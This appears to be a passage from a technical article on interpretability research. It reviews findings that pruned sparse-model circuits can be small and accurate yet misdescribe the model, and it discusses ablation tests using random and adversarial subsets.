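In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the method on three tasks in simple English. In the first, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the second, a simplified form of IOI, it chooses "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the third, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

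The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than an ordinary model, held up on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, so Drori used it for the remaining experiments. These showed several ways the circuits differed from the model they came from.

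Drori changed the correct answers in the pronoun task so that "is" should follow a male name and "when" a female one. The model has no reason to follow this rule, yet the pruning method found circuits of about 30 nodes that were over 95% accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the larger size is some reassurance, but an accurate 30-node circuit doesn't prove that the model performs the task.

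In the intact model, one head finds the name by attending strongly to it. The pruned circuit contains none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only nodes that are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. It moves the right information, but by a different method from the intact model's. Mean ablation probably wouldn't prevent this failure. If a head's keys are all fixed at the same average, the head can't distinguish between tokens and again attends to them equally.

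Some nodes play different roles in the intact and pruned models. A node in the first layer responds to male names in the intact model and to female names in the pruned one. Another node distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning.

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) reports a similar effect in GPT-2. Removing the 30% of MLP neurons with the lowest magnitude left all 26 heads of the IOI circuit in place, but the name movers' contributions changed sign. The model then chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. A list of heads doesn't capture how each head's role depends on what the other components are doing.

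For the simplified IOI task, Drori searched for circuits on prompts in which the two names always had opposite genders. On these prompts, the model can choose the correct pronoun by either of two rules, matching the first name's gender or choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule also works when both names have the same gender.

The intact model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they used the second rule.

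Ablating such a circuit in the full model might reveal the error, because the rule the model normally uses would still work. The ablation might not reveal it if the two rules share nodes. Testing circuits on same-gender prompts is simpler and more direct.

### How far the criticism reaches

Drori's results show that a small, readable circuit with a low loss can misdescribe the model. They are weaker evidence about Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because Drori trained different models on different text and most of the failures come from zero ablation. Drori suggests that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted how the unpruned model would behave on new kinds of input, a test that many of Drori's IOI circuits failed.

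Rescaling, rather than the baseline, may cause part of the problem. Pruning reduces the norm of the residual stream, which the model normalises before computing the logits. This can amplify a circuit's weak signal for the right answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values from the intact run, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

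Drori concludes that researchers shouldn't judge methods only by how small a circuit they can find at a given loss. Drori had done this when choosing zero ablation, which looked better by that standard.

### Ablation errors that cancel

A search over circuits decides which nodes to keep and therefore which to ablate. In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on dividing models' weights into subcomponents argued that this gives the search too much freedom, because it can choose ablations that each do serious damage but cancel one another out.

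Suppose a model's logit difference is the sum of three contributions, +4 from node A, +4 from node B and −4 from node D. The total is 4. A search proposes B alone as the circuit and ablates the other two:

| Ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| neither A nor D | 4 |
| A | 0 |
| D | 8 |
| both A and D | 4 |

The circuit has a faithfulness of 100%, so by this test A and D are irrelevant. But ablating either one alone changes the score by 4.

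The search has many ways to find such coincidences in a large model. A graph with 10,000 nodes contains about 10⁸⁷ different circuits of 30 nodes. The pronoun task uses only ten names, and the answer depends only on the name. Even if a random circuit had a 1% chance of giving a suitable answer for each name, independently of the others, about 10⁶⁷ circuits would pass. Real circuits aren't independent draws, and most would be hard to find, but a narrow set of prompts puts few limits on the search. Drori also cites earlier work in which masking networks with random weights produced good performance on image tasks, even though these networks had no trained mechanism to find.

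Mean ablation may make each error smaller, since the mean is usually closer to a node's normal values than zero is, but the remaining errors can still cancel each other out.

### Ablating random and adversarial subsets

The remedy proposed in the reply is to ablate subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. As in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a researcher can draw the subsets at random or search for the most damaging one. If those nodes don't matter, ablating either kind of subset shouldn't change the output much. In the example, ablating only A or only D would expose the false circuit. The researcher has to record the size of the change in each run, because the average of the four scores in the table is exactly 4.

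Random and adversarial subsets differ greatly in how strict they are. Suppose 100 nodes lie outside the circuit, and ablating them changes the score by +0.5 for half of them and −0.5 for the other half. Ablating all 100 changes nothing. If each node has an even chance of being ablated, the standard deviation of the change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i e_i^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 2.5,$$

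where $e_i$ is the effect of ablating node *i*. An adversary would ablate only the 50 nodes whose loss lowers the score, and lower it by 25.

An unrestricted adversary can also make a good circuit fail the test. With 10,000 outside nodes whose effects are only ±0.001 each, a random subset typically changes the score by a negligible 0.05, but the worst subset changes it by 5. If these effects are noise that varies from prompt to prompt, the adversary would be finding that subset by fitting the noise. The proposed remedy therefore makes the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't fit the noise in each one.

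This test doesn't replace completeness, because each can miss what the other detects. In the example with A, B and D, ablating B takes both the circuit and the full model to 0, so the incompleteness score is zero and the false circuit passes the completeness test. Ablating random subsets of the complement exposes it. In the OR example, if the proposed circuit is *C*₁, ablating any part of *C*₂ leaves the answer intact because *C*₁ still works. *C*₁ passes the subset test, and only ablating *C*₁ reveals that the model has a second way to do the task.
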